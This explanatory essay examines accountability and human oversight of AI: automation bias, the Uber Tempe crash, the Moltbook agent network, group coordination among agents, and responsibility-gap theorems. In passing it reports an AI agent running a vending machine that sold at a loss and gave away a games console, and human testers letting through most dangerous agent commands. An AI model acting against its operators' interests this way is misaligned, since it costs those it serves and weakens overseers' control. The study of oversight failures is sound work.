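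Several of the findings concern abilities that Article 14 is meant to secure. Explanations of an algorithm's output have led people to trust it more even when it was wrong. Seeing how a model worked made people worse at detecting its errors. Automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. American judges could override risk scores, and often did so to detain defendants whom the algorithm had recommended for release. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. However, Green also reports that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The studies are at least five years old, but Anthropic's testers let through most of the dangerous commands, which suggests that better AI has not removed the problem.

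The second part of the argument is that ineffective oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, provided they kept their own discretion. It upheld the defendant Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentences. If the score is meant to improve sentences, it has to change some, so the court should have examined whether COMPAS was accurate and fair enough to do that.

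Oversight rules can also shift blame from the people who sell and adopt a system to the people who use it. Detroit's police wrongly arrested a Black man after an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said facial recognition had not failed. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators could have done better, but Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they chose to use the system in a largely Black city even though it was known to be less accurate on Black faces.

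### The moral crumple zone and the crash in Tempe

The Detroit investigators were in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish uses the term for cases in which people wrongly assign responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to the summary published by EPIC, an ethnography organisation.

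A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018 is a good test of this idea. A test car that Uber had fitted with its own driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

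| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle, later as an unknown object and a cyclist |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent, but its design rules out emergency braking |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
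| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

The software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. It was designed to leave the emergency to the operator once it could no longer avoid a crash by braking within its limits. That point came 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for a driver who needed 1.5 seconds to react. The operator could have prevented the crash only if she had already been watching the road, as her job required. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

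The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed. Uber switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking when its own software was driving, without fully replacing them. Cameras recorded the operators, but Uber rarely checked the footage. According to Fortune (2019), the company had gone from two operators per car to one less than five months before the crash, and the unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Investigators described long periods of distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation, so Uber could have expected them. They also criticised Arizona's weak supervision of such tests and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs.

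Only the operator faced criminal charges. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber as a company. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The operator only partly fits Elish's definition of a crumple zone. She had the power and time to act, and would have had the knowledge if she had watched the road, so she had more control than the definition suggests. But she did not control how the braking was designed, whether she had a second operator with her or whether anyone watched the footage, and prosecutors did not charge the people who did. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, monitored operators' attention in real time and left Volvo's safety systems on, which shows how much the company could do. It told investigators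 that its new software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### Whether a named overseer will refuse unsafe work

There is still a case for naming one person. An employee who expects to take the blame has a reason to refuse an unsafe workload, and a company may find it harder to ignore a written refusal from the person legally assigned to the job. Others also know whom to warn. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* reports a 2025 survey by the software company Asana in which a third of 2,025 office workers in Britain and the United States did not know whom to contact about an AI problem. Article 26 strengthens the case by making it illegal for a deployer to give its overseer no authority or support.

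But a person will refuse only if refusing is the safer choice. Suppose the recruiter sees a 10 per cent chance of losing her job if she refuses to supervise twenty agents, and a 2 per cent chance of losing it over their mistakes if she accepts. If naming her as overseer raises the risk of accepting to 6 per cent, refusing is still riskier. Protection against retaliation could make refusing the safer choice.

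She can also refuse a job only over problems she can see in advance. She can see how many agents she would oversee and that she would have no colleague to help, but not a hidden fault in how the agents rate unusual careers. The prospect of blame doesn't keep someone alert through hours in which nothing happens. Uber's operator had good reason to watch the road but didn't. The prospect of blame may therefore work better when a person is deciding whether to take on a job than while they are doing it, and it cannot help where no individual is responsible.

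### Duties on organisations and limits in the agents

Green would keep human oversight rather than let algorithms decide alone. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why it suits the decision and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. For the retailer, a similar rule would mean testing the recruiter with all twenty agents before they assessed a real applicant. Such a rule puts the burden of proof on the people who choose the system. But an agency could pass the test with five agents and later add fifteen, so someone would need to repeat the test.

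Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators need to monitor AI agents continually, because the Act assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine and lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to employees who asked. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The test in Anthropic's offices poorly predicted how the agent would perform at the newspaper. The losses came from a series of decisions, each of which an overseer might have approved. They also warn that because so many companies help build and run an agent, each may lack information that another has.

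Courts may hold more parties liable without any new law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 decision in which a federal court in California allowed a claim that Workday, which supplies applicant-screening software, had acted as the employers' agent. If that reasoning prevails, a rejected applicant could pursue the vendor as well as the employer.

Another approach is to restrict what the agents can do. IMDA recommends building important limits into the system around an agent, because the agent may not follow an instruction in its prompt. In one of its case studies, a human resources director sets a spending limit for each run of a payroll agent at the company Terminal 3, and separate secure hardware blocks any payment above that limit. The retailer could similarly let its agents rank applicants but give them no access to email, so that a person has to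 release each rejection.

Blycha and colleagues would extend such limits across organisations. They propose registering every agent to an identified person or company, checking its legal authority each time it acts, and providing a way to withdraw that authority immediately. They list practical testing as an open question. Registration would make it easier to identify who is accountable for an agent, and the check could stop an agent that exceeded its authority. But the retailer's agents are authorised to assess applicants, so the check would not catch a wrong assessment. If the recruiter releases 1,728 rejections with one click, the system will record that a person approved each one.

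## Moltbook and tests of who steers a mixed group

In the recruiter's case, the log would list AI agents' decisions under a person's name. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has the opposite problem. Every post is recorded under an agent's name, even if a person was behind it, and researchers have tried to find out how often that happens.

### A social network for AI agents

Moltbook opened in late January 2026. It resembles the discussion site Reddit, but only AI agents may post, comment and vote, while people watch. Within days, agents were discussing their own consciousness, founding a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. Huamani (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that Elon Musk spoke of the "very early stages of the singularity" and that some people appeared to be posing as AI.

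Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that wakes an agent on a schedule called its heartbeat. An owner could influence an agent by writing the personality file it reads whenever it wakes, or could tell it at any time what to post. Moltbook's instructions also suggested topics, and a security hole in the first days let outsiders post as any agent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that a typical agent works more like a programmable persona than an independent actor, though some owners give their agents more freedom than others.

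Observers could not tell from reading a post whether an owner had dictated it or an agent had written it during a scheduled run. The number of agents was also misleading. Moltbook claimed to have 1.5 million, but the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind them, or about 88 agents per account.

Meta bought Moltbook in March. In October, Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) reported that ten accounts had written 52 per cent of the posts in a sample from June to September, compared with 6 per cent in the early viral phase. Engineering and security had largely replaced consciousness and religion as topics. Exame found clear signs of automation but no proof that the agents chose what to publish.

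### The timing of posts

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the heartbeat to look for human involvement. An agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals, whereas an owner prompts it whenever they have time or an idea. Li measured how uneven the intervals between an agent's posts were using the coefficient of variation, which is their standard deviation divided by their average. Intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a value of about 0.2. Intervals of half an hour, half an hour, one hour and 14 hours have the same average, but their value is well above 1.

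Li collected posts and comments that 55,932 agents wrote in Moltbook's first two weeks. Only agents with at least five posts had enough intervals to classify.

| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Agents | Share of classified agents | Share of all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Above 1 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
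| Too few posts | None | 46,094 | – | 82.4% |

Li's main result, that people influenced more than half of the agents, applies to only about a sixth of them, because the rest posted too rarely for anyone to judge their timing.

### What the outage tested

On 31 January the security breach forced Moltbook offline, and it returned on 3 February. Li calls this a 44-hour outage, although the times given in the paper are almost 68 hours apart. Moltbook had cancelled every agent's login credentials, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reasoned that owners who were actively prompting their agents would notice this first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li treats this as the main confirmation of the method, because neither post content nor owner profiles showed any relation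 to timing.

The test is weaker than it looks because how soon an agent returned depended on how attentive its owner was, and an attentive owner might reconnect an agent and then leave it alone. The paper also contradicts itself, since in another passage the scheduled agents return before the human-run ones, without needing to be reconnected.

The outage could also make an agent's timing look irregular. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours for two days before the outage and seven days after it. A single 68-hour gap would raise its coefficient of variation to about 1.7, and Li's method would class this regular agent as human-influenced. Li describes removing intervals of less than a second but does not mention removing the outage. Agents that came back within hours had probably posted before the outage, so many of them would have this gap, while agents that joined later would not.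 This could explain part of the difference between early returners and the rest. Li has published the data and code, so another researcher could repeat the analysis without the gap.

### Where the viral episodes came from

Li also traced six topics that had attracted attention outside Moltbook. For each, Li searched for the earliest post with certain keywords, classified the timing of its author's posts, and compared how common the topic was before and after the outage.

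| Topic | First author's timing | Fall in the topic's share | Li's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| Stories about "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by Moltbook |
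| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

An earlier version of the paper, which Complex quoted, traced only three of the six to irregular accounts. The later version adds the hostile manifestos to that group because they declined steeply once owners had to reconnect. But stories about "my human" did too, and Li attributes those to a phrase in Moltbook's instructions. A topic can also become less common because people or agents lose interest in it.

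Li stresses that no viral topic began with a clearly autonomous agent, but this is weak evidence about who starts viral topics. Only four of the accounts that first posted on these topics had a classification, and only 15.3 per cent of all classified agents counted as autonomous. Four agents drawn at random would include no autonomous one about 51 per cent of the time (0.847⁴). The first account to use a keyword also may not have started the trend. The earliest post Li identifies for consciousness, for example, was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI.

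Some episodes have more direct evidence of human involvement. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. People probably contributed to much of what made the platform famous, but Li's statistics alone do not establish that these stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

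### What irregular timing can prove

Irregular timing shows that something other than a steady timer affected when an agent posted, which could be a person or the agent's own choices. If an agent wakes every 30 minutes and has a 10 per cent chance of posting each time, it posts every five hours on average, and its coefficient of variation is about 0.95, just below Li's threshold for human influence. If each had made only a few posts, many such agents would exceed the threshold by chance, even though nobody had prompted them.

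*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still posting at the end of the study. The busiest had performed 58,995 actions with a median interval of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do by hand. The count included comments, which Li left out because agents often write them in reaction to other posts. Even so, the busiest agent shows that software can produce very irregular timing by acting in bursts with long pauses between them.

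Even when a person caused the irregularity, they may not have chosen the content. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a separate study of OpenClaw agents, found that most actions that looked autonomous involved a person, who might restart a failed job or trigger a heartbeat by hand. An owner who tells an agent to check its messages determines when it acts but leaves it to decide what to write.

Proof that a machine wrote the posts would not settle who steers the agent either. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) examines three Moltbook agents whose activity carries machine signatures that, Lewis argues, rule out a human puppeteer. Such signatures can show that no person was operating the agent by hand, but an owner may still have shaped it in advance. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 agents on Moltbook for a week, waking each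 about 400 times on a schedule. The researchers had steered the agents beforehand through personality files, and agents that differed only in those files behaved very differently. One told to speak rarely averaged 9 words per message, while one designed to explain things averaged 261.

In a more extreme case from Li's own data, four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments in the first part of the study, almost all on a single day. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Li infers that one person ran all four with a script, but the accounts' comments were more varied than usual, which may point to several people. Either way, somebody could flood the platform without prompting each comment.

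Timing is therefore better evidence of what triggered a post than of who decided its content. To measure how often Li's method is right, researchers would need owners' records of when they prompted their agents and what they asked for. Li acknowledges having none.

### Two switches and one light

A complete record of who prompted each post would still not show whether the agents did anything together that they would not have done separately. On Moltbook they seem to have interacted very little. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91 per cent of authors never commented under their own posts, and that in 86 per cent of discussions no comment received a reply. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents barely adapted to each other and that none gained lasting influence. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) did find patterns familiar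 from human communities, such as a few posts getting most of the attention. But such patterns can arise without coordination, and they don't show who steers the group.

Information theory offers a more direct test of whether a group is more than its parts. A staircase light with one switch downstairs and another upstairs illustrates the idea. The light is on when the switches are in different positions and off when they are in the same one, a rule logicians call exclusive-or.

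| Downstairs switch | Upstairs switch | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | Off |
| Down | Up | On |
| Up | Down | On |
| Up | Up | Off |

Suppose each switch is equally likely to be up or down, whatever the position of the other. A person who sees both switches knows whether the light is on, but seeing only one allows no better than a random guess. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here each switch alone provides 0 bits about the light, and the two together provide 1 bit, which removes all the uncertainty.

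Researchers call this extra information synergy, but it does not measure how well a team performs, so "joint information" is a clearer name. Its opposite is redundancy. If two people read the same thermometer, asking both reveals no more about the temperature than asking either one.

### Ten agents guess a number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looked for joint information in groups of ten AI agents. In each round, every agent chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not see each other's guesses or know how many others there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

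Repeatedly halving the range is a good strategy for an agent playing alone, but ten agents that all do this can get stuck. Suppose the target is 134. The agents all guess 25 first, for a total of 250, and then move together to 12, 18, 15, 13 and 14. The last two guesses give totals of 130 and 140. To reach 134, six agents have to choose 13 while four choose 14, so the agents must start behaving differently from each other.

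Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received only the rules and advice to halve the range. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. In the last condition, each agent received a character and was also told to think about what the others might guess.

One of Riedl's measures compares the group with the sum of its members. If *V* is the group's error, meaning its total minus the target, and *X* is one agent's guess, then

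score = *I*(*V* now; *V* next round) − the sum of *I*(*X* now; *V* next round) over all agents.

*I* stands for mutual information. A positive score means that the group's present error provides more information about its next error than the sum of what each guess provides separately. A negative score does not rule out joint information, because redundancy can hide it. If ten agents always make the same guess, and each guess provides the same half a bit about the next error, the formula subtracts that half a bit ten times and gives 0.5 − 5 = −4.5.

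Riedl therefore also measured how much two agents' guesses together reveal about the pair's next guesses that neither reveals alone. Another measure was how well three agents' guesses predict the group's next error, and whether they predict it better than the guesses of the best two. Riedl compared the results with those from shuffled data, because small samples can make unrelated numbers appear connected.

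| Measure | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group predicts more than the sum of its members | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Groups with significant joint information in pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents predict the group's next error | No | No | Yes |
| Three agents predict it better than the best pair | Slightly | No | No |

Riedl concludes that the instruction to think about others turned a collection of agents into an integrated group. The results for three agents support this, but the results for pairs would rank the same condition last. Under a stricter comparison, with agents that halve the range, only the groups told to think about others showed joint information in pairs. The conclusion therefore depends a good deal on the choice of measure. On the first measure, only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups gave a significant result, fewer than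 the 5 per cent expected by chance, so the evidence comes from pooling many groups, and the measure cannot show with confidence whether a particular team is more than the sum of its parts.

Telling agents to think about others did not significantly change how often groups reached the target. Neither joint information nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. This makes sense because agents in this game need to pursue the same total while making different guesses. Riedl found similar signs of coordination with other capable models, though the small model Llama 3.1 8B solved the task in only 5.5 to 14 per cent of games.

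### Joint behaviour, a shared goal and control

Joint behaviour does not show that a group is pursuing a goal, and neither shows that nobody can change what the group does. The staircase light depends entirely on the combination of its switches, but it has no goal, and anyone at either switch can turn it on or off. Many of Riedl's plain groups also showed joint information while swinging between too high and too low without settling on the target.

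An orchestra acts jointly, because the players constantly adjust to each other and share the goal of playing the piece well. Yet if the conductor slows down, so does the orchestra. A recording of a concert might not show who was leading, since the baton and the music would stay together even if the conductor were following the players. One could find out by asking the conductor to slow down when the players did not expect it.

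The same is true of Riedl's experiment, where the agents acted jointly but Riedl chose the target, wrote the prompts and could change how the groups coordinated. When agents running on the model Qwen3 got stuck in endless reasoning about each other, Riedl made them more reliable by adding a one-sentence instruction to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

One can test for group agency, or whether a group has a goal, by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the group adapts. Testing whether a particular person controls the group requires changing what that person does.

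### Changing one person's instruction

Suppose a team of four people and six AI agents has to choose between two suppliers, A and B. Researchers run the task 200 times with similar teams. In 100 randomly chosen runs, they privately ask one person to get the team to choose A, and in the other 100 they ask that person to get it to choose B. If the teams choose A in 70 of the first 100 runs and 30 of the others, changing what one person was asked to do has shifted the outcome by 40 percentage points. If the figures are 52 and 48, the difference could easily be chance. The researchers would then repeat the test for each of the other people.

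The researchers need to give the person a result to aim for. Suppose they instead told someone to set the downstairs switch up in half the trials and down in the other half, while another person set the upstairs switch at random. The light would be on half the time whether the downstairs switch was up or down, so the researchers would measure an effect of zero, even though the person downstairs could have changed the light in every trial.

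A group that pursues its goal well may cancel out what one member does. If a person took one of the ten places in the guessing game and raised their guess from 13 to 23, the total would rise from 134 to 144. The others would hear "too high" and lower their guesses, perhaps until the total was back at 134. The person's guess would then have no lasting effect, but whoever set the target could still move the total by changing the target. The test therefore has to cover everyone who can affect the outcome, including people outside the team who set its goals.

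Variations of the test can show which of the three conditions for individual control a person lacked. If the person succeeds only when the researchers explain which action will work, they had the power but lacked the knowledge. If they succeed when the instruction comes at the start but fail when it comes halfway through, they ran out of time. If no one succeeds alone, the researchers should try pairs, since the two doctors in the clinic could decide the outcome only together.

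Several recent experiments come close to this design. Wilson and colleagues changed one agent's instructions at a time but measured only that agent's behaviour. Riedl changed every agent's instructions in a group at once. The 2026 trial at Gap included people but gave the procedure to whole pairs. None of these experiments isolates the effect one person could have on a mixed group's result. Researchers could do so on a platform for live experiments, such as *Pairit*, by giving one human member a private instruction.

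Moltbook is the nearest thing to a test on a large group. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe how agents fetch a checklist from the platform's server every 30 minutes and carry it out step by step. They used archived copies of the platform's instructions to identify six changes over 40 days, and compared the agents' behaviour before and after. New limits on posting and new content filters had an immediate effect, and a redesign of the checklist in March halved the number of posts per day. Agents ignored advice to upvote good posts until it became an explicit step in the checklist. They also ignored advice to stay on topic.

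Nobody assigned these changes at random, so other events may have contributed. Still, it is hard to explain otherwise why agents followed the advice to upvote only once it was on the checklist. Whoever edited that file could change the routine of a very large number of agents without knowing their owners or reading their posts. Moltbook's staff therefore had considerable control over how much the agents posted, and apparently much less over what they wrote.

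## Whether responsibility can always be traced to individuals

Changing one person's instruction can show whether that person is able to change a group's result, but not who should answer for a bad result. In some cases, perhaps nobody should. Philosophers have argued about such responsibility gaps for two decades. More recently, logicians and computer scientists have tried to prove when they must occur, with mixed success.

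### Four gaps or none

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in *The responsibility gap* (2004), a paper about machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, retells one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns to shorten its passengers' waiting times. The maker may be able to prove that the lift will eventually do this well, but can't predict where it will go at a given moment. If nobody knows enough about such machines, or controls them enough, to be responsible for them, society must either stop using them, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody answers for some of what they do.

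Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one gap out of four.

| Kind of responsibility | What it means | How AI can leave a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong, because of one's intention, knowledge or control | Nobody could individually have predicted or prevented an automated car's crash |
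| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons to other people | A doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with an AI system |
| Public accountability | Officials explaining their decisions to the public | A contractor can't or won't say why its software made mistakes with welfare benefits |
| Active responsibility | Working to prevent harm and promote shared goals | A manager sincerely believes that a product's effect on privacy is not her concern |

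Large bureaucracies produced all of these gaps long before AI, and political theorists call this the problem of many hands. A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. If an insurer pays everyone a driverless car injures, the victims may still never find out why the car hit them.

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises the philosopher Daniel Tigard's argument that responsibility gaps do not exist. He argues that if we can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible. If we can't, and the machine is not a fit target for blame, then nobody deserves blame and it is a mistake to demand a culprit.

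Tigard's argument is persuasive for culpability. A bridge can collapse even though its engineers took every reasonable precaution, and most people accept that nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some such gaps are acceptable, but they reply that the comparison assumes a settled standard of reasonable care, which lawyers are still trying to work out for AI. The argument is also much weaker against the other gaps in the table, because a family that loses its benefits deserves an explanation from the agency whether or not anybody did wrong.

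Peter Königs takes a middle position, arguing that responsibility gaps may exist but need not worry us much. On his view, they arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, since a negligent manufacturer is still to blame for what its machine does. Champagne objects that a harmless responsibility gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This objection is mostly about wording, because Königs could say "blameless harm" instead and keep the same view.

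Champagne's more substantial argument is about incentives. People are more careful when they expect to answer for harm, and the makers of a truly autonomous robot could always say that they had no influence on its decision. But Champagne counts a robot as autonomous only if its maker contributes nothing to the particular act, and no machine in the cases above meets that standard. The maker of the learning lift can't predict which floor it will visit next, but can make sure that its doors never open between floors. A maker is negligent if it ignores a kind of accident that it could have foreseen.

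Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, point to evidence from the cognitive sciences that even when no machine is involved, people often don't fully know what they are doing or control it well. We still hold them responsible. If responsibility required perfect foresight, there would be responsibility gaps throughout ordinary human action.

One could also trace responsibility back to whoever switched the machine on. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, imagines an automated car factory that does nothing until a person presses a button. One day the robots find that a part is missing, build a substitute from other parts and finish a car that differs from the design. Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything, but concedes that it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button responsible for the whole result. There is always such a person, but they may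 not have known what would happen or been able to stop it.

### A vote in which nobody is responsible

A responsibility gap can also come from a group's decision rules, even when every member is a competent adult. Naumov and Tao (2025) study such gaps in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*. They define a member as responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the process, that member could have guaranteed the opposite outcome whatever the others did.

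They illustrate this with a US Senate of two senators who vote by secret ballot. The Vice President votes only to break a tie.

| The senators | The Vice President | Result | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both vote yes | Has no vote | Yes | Nobody |
| Both vote no | Has no vote | No | Nobody |
| Disagree | Votes yes | Yes | The Vice President |
| Disagree | Votes no | No | The Vice President |

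When both senators vote yes, neither could have guaranteed a no, because a single no vote would have passed the decision to the Vice President, who might have said yes. The Vice President had no say in that case. When the senators disagree, the Vice President can guarantee either result. Naumov and Tao call a member in that position a dictator.

A procedure is an "elected dictatorship" if, however events unfold, some member is a dictator at some point, though not necessarily the same member each time. Naumov and Tao prove that if everyone knows what has happened so far, a procedure has no responsibility gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. Whatever a dictator does, that member could have guaranteed the opposite outcome, so someone is always responsible. Conversely, no combination of votes, vetoes and committees can close every gap unless it lets one member alone decide the outcome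 at some point.

In another example, a university dean who dislikes unpopular decisions can say yes, say no or pass the matter to a committee of three, which decides by majority in a secret ballot. No committee member can guarantee the outcome, so none of them is responsible. The dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides, because the dean could have decided otherwise. Most people would probably agree that delegating the decision shouldn't free the dean from responsibility.

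The dictator could also be a machine, because the theorem applies to any agents, "artificial or otherwise". Suppose a company replaces the dean with a software orchestrator that either settles a request itself or sends it to three employees for a vote. The procedure still has no gap in Naumov and Tao's sense, but the only responsible member is the software.

Whether that is good enough depends on whether software can be responsible for anything. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* argues that it can, and List has suggested that some AI systems could bear a form of moral and legal responsibility, as group agents do. If software can't be responsible, the theorem closes one gap and leaves Matthias's open. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, suggest that for now an artificial agent's owners and makers should probably take over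 its responsibility. A victim would then have someone to seek redress from, but the owner may have been no more able than the three employees to guarantee a different result.

### How demanding the definition is

The theorem requires somebody to be responsible for every outcome, including the harmless ones. Naumov and Tao describe the rule for launching American nuclear missiles, under which the President must give the order and two officers must then turn keys 12 feet apart at the same time. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, because any of them could have prevented it. If the missiles are not launched, nobody is responsible, because no one person could have guaranteed a launch. This counts as a gap, although the rule is meant to keep any one person from being able to guarantee a launch.

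A designer who only wants someone to be responsible for disasters therefore doesn't need a dictator. Jiang and Naumov, who consider only bad outcomes, give the example of two factories on a river whose fish die only if both factories pollute it. If the fish die, both factories are responsible, because either could have saved them by not polluting. Jiang and Naumov use "diffusion of responsibility" to mean a situation like this, in which several parties could each have prevented the harm. Psychologists use the phrase for how people tend to behave in such situations.

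Changing the order of decisions is sometimes enough to close a responsibility gap. Jiang and Naumov imagine a dance team of one woman and two men, in which the woman and at least one man must arrive wearing the same colour. If they all choose at once and turn up in red, white and blue, none of them could have guaranteed a match. If the woman chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible for a failure.

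Other gaps remain whatever order the members decide in. In many US states, a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if both the clemency board and the governor agree to clemency. If both refuse, neither could have guaranteed the prisoner's life, whichever decided first. Gaps can also be hard to detect. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking a procedure for them belongs to a class of problems for which computer scientists expect no efficient method, even if each member acts only once and in a fixed order. An organisation with three members can check every combination of decisions, but one with hundreds of agents may not be able to.

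Under Naumov and Tao's definition, a person is responsible only if they could have guaranteed a different result. In the clinic with two doctors and an AI system, doctor B could have stopped the drug by changing one answer, given how the others voted. But the others might have voted differently, so doctor B could not have guaranteed this and is not responsible. Under a looser definition, doctor B would be responsible if changing that answer would have changed the result with the other votes held fixed. This would leave fewer responsibility gaps, but a doctor could then be blamed despite having no way of knowing that their answer was decisive.

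Missing information makes responsibility harder still to trace. Naumov and Tao describe a draw in which Alice hides a long and a short straw in her hand and Bob picks one. One choice would guarantee the result he wants, but he doesn't know which. It seems wrong to blame him if he picks the other, so they count a member as responsible only if that member had the power to prevent the outcome and knew how. Under this stricter condition, having no responsibility gaps is no longer equivalent to being an elected dictatorship. It falls between two versions of elected dictatorship that differ in how much the dictator has to know. The commanders in the Minab case were apparently in a position like Bob's.

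### The Accountability Horizon

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) make the much more ambitious claim that once AI agents in a mixed group reach a certain level of autonomy, no way of dividing responsibility among its members can be legitimate, and that anyone can calculate that level. If that were right, a company could find out before deploying a system whether anyone could legitimately be held responsible for what it does.

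In one paper, a human-agent collective is a group of people and AI agents who influence each other's actions, and two kinds of autonomy are measured on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent's executive autonomy is the probability that it does something outside the range that its human supervisor would approve. Its epistemic autonomy is the share of the uncertainty about its beliefs that remains once the supervisor's beliefs are known. The two values are then multiplied. In one of the paper's invented examples, an AI system that recommends treatments has an executive autonomy of 0.25 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.70, which gives 0.175.

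The theorem is about feedback loops that contain at least one person and one AI agent, such as a doctor correcting a diagnostic system, which then changes its advice. Λ is the lowest product of the two autonomies among the AI agents in such loops, and |*C*| is the number of members in the smallest loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga then set out four axioms that a legitimate division of responsibility must satisfy.

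| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Attributability | Only members whose actions affect the outcome's probability bear any responsibility for it |
| Foreseeability | No member's share exceeds the probability that the member could give the outcome when acting |
| Non-vacuity | At least one member's share reaches some fixed minimum |
| Completeness | The shares add up to exactly 1 |

The proof has three steps. It begins with an outcome that only members of the smallest loop can affect, so by attributability only they can bear responsibility for it. The next step uses a bound that the paper derives separately. Each member's actions depend on how the others respond, and part of each AI agent's behaviour is hidden from everyone else, so nobody in the loop can give the outcome a probability above 1 − Λ. By the foreseeability axiom, nobody's share can exceed that either, and all the shares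 together come to at most |*C*| × (1 − Λ). Finally, completeness requires them to add up to 1. That is impossible if

Λ > 1 − 1/|*C*|.

Tibebu and Shemtaga call the value on the right the Accountability Horizon. The non-vacuity axiom plays no part in the contradiction.

The main example is an invented trading firm with ten human traders and compliance officers and eight trading agents. Its smallest mixed loop has three members, so the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667. Λ is 0.621, just below the threshold, so each of the three can bear up to 0.379 of the responsibility. Together they can bear 1.137, which is more than the 1 needed. If the agents become slightly more autonomous and Λ rises to 0.700, each member can bear only 0.3. The total is then 0.9, so 10 per cent of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

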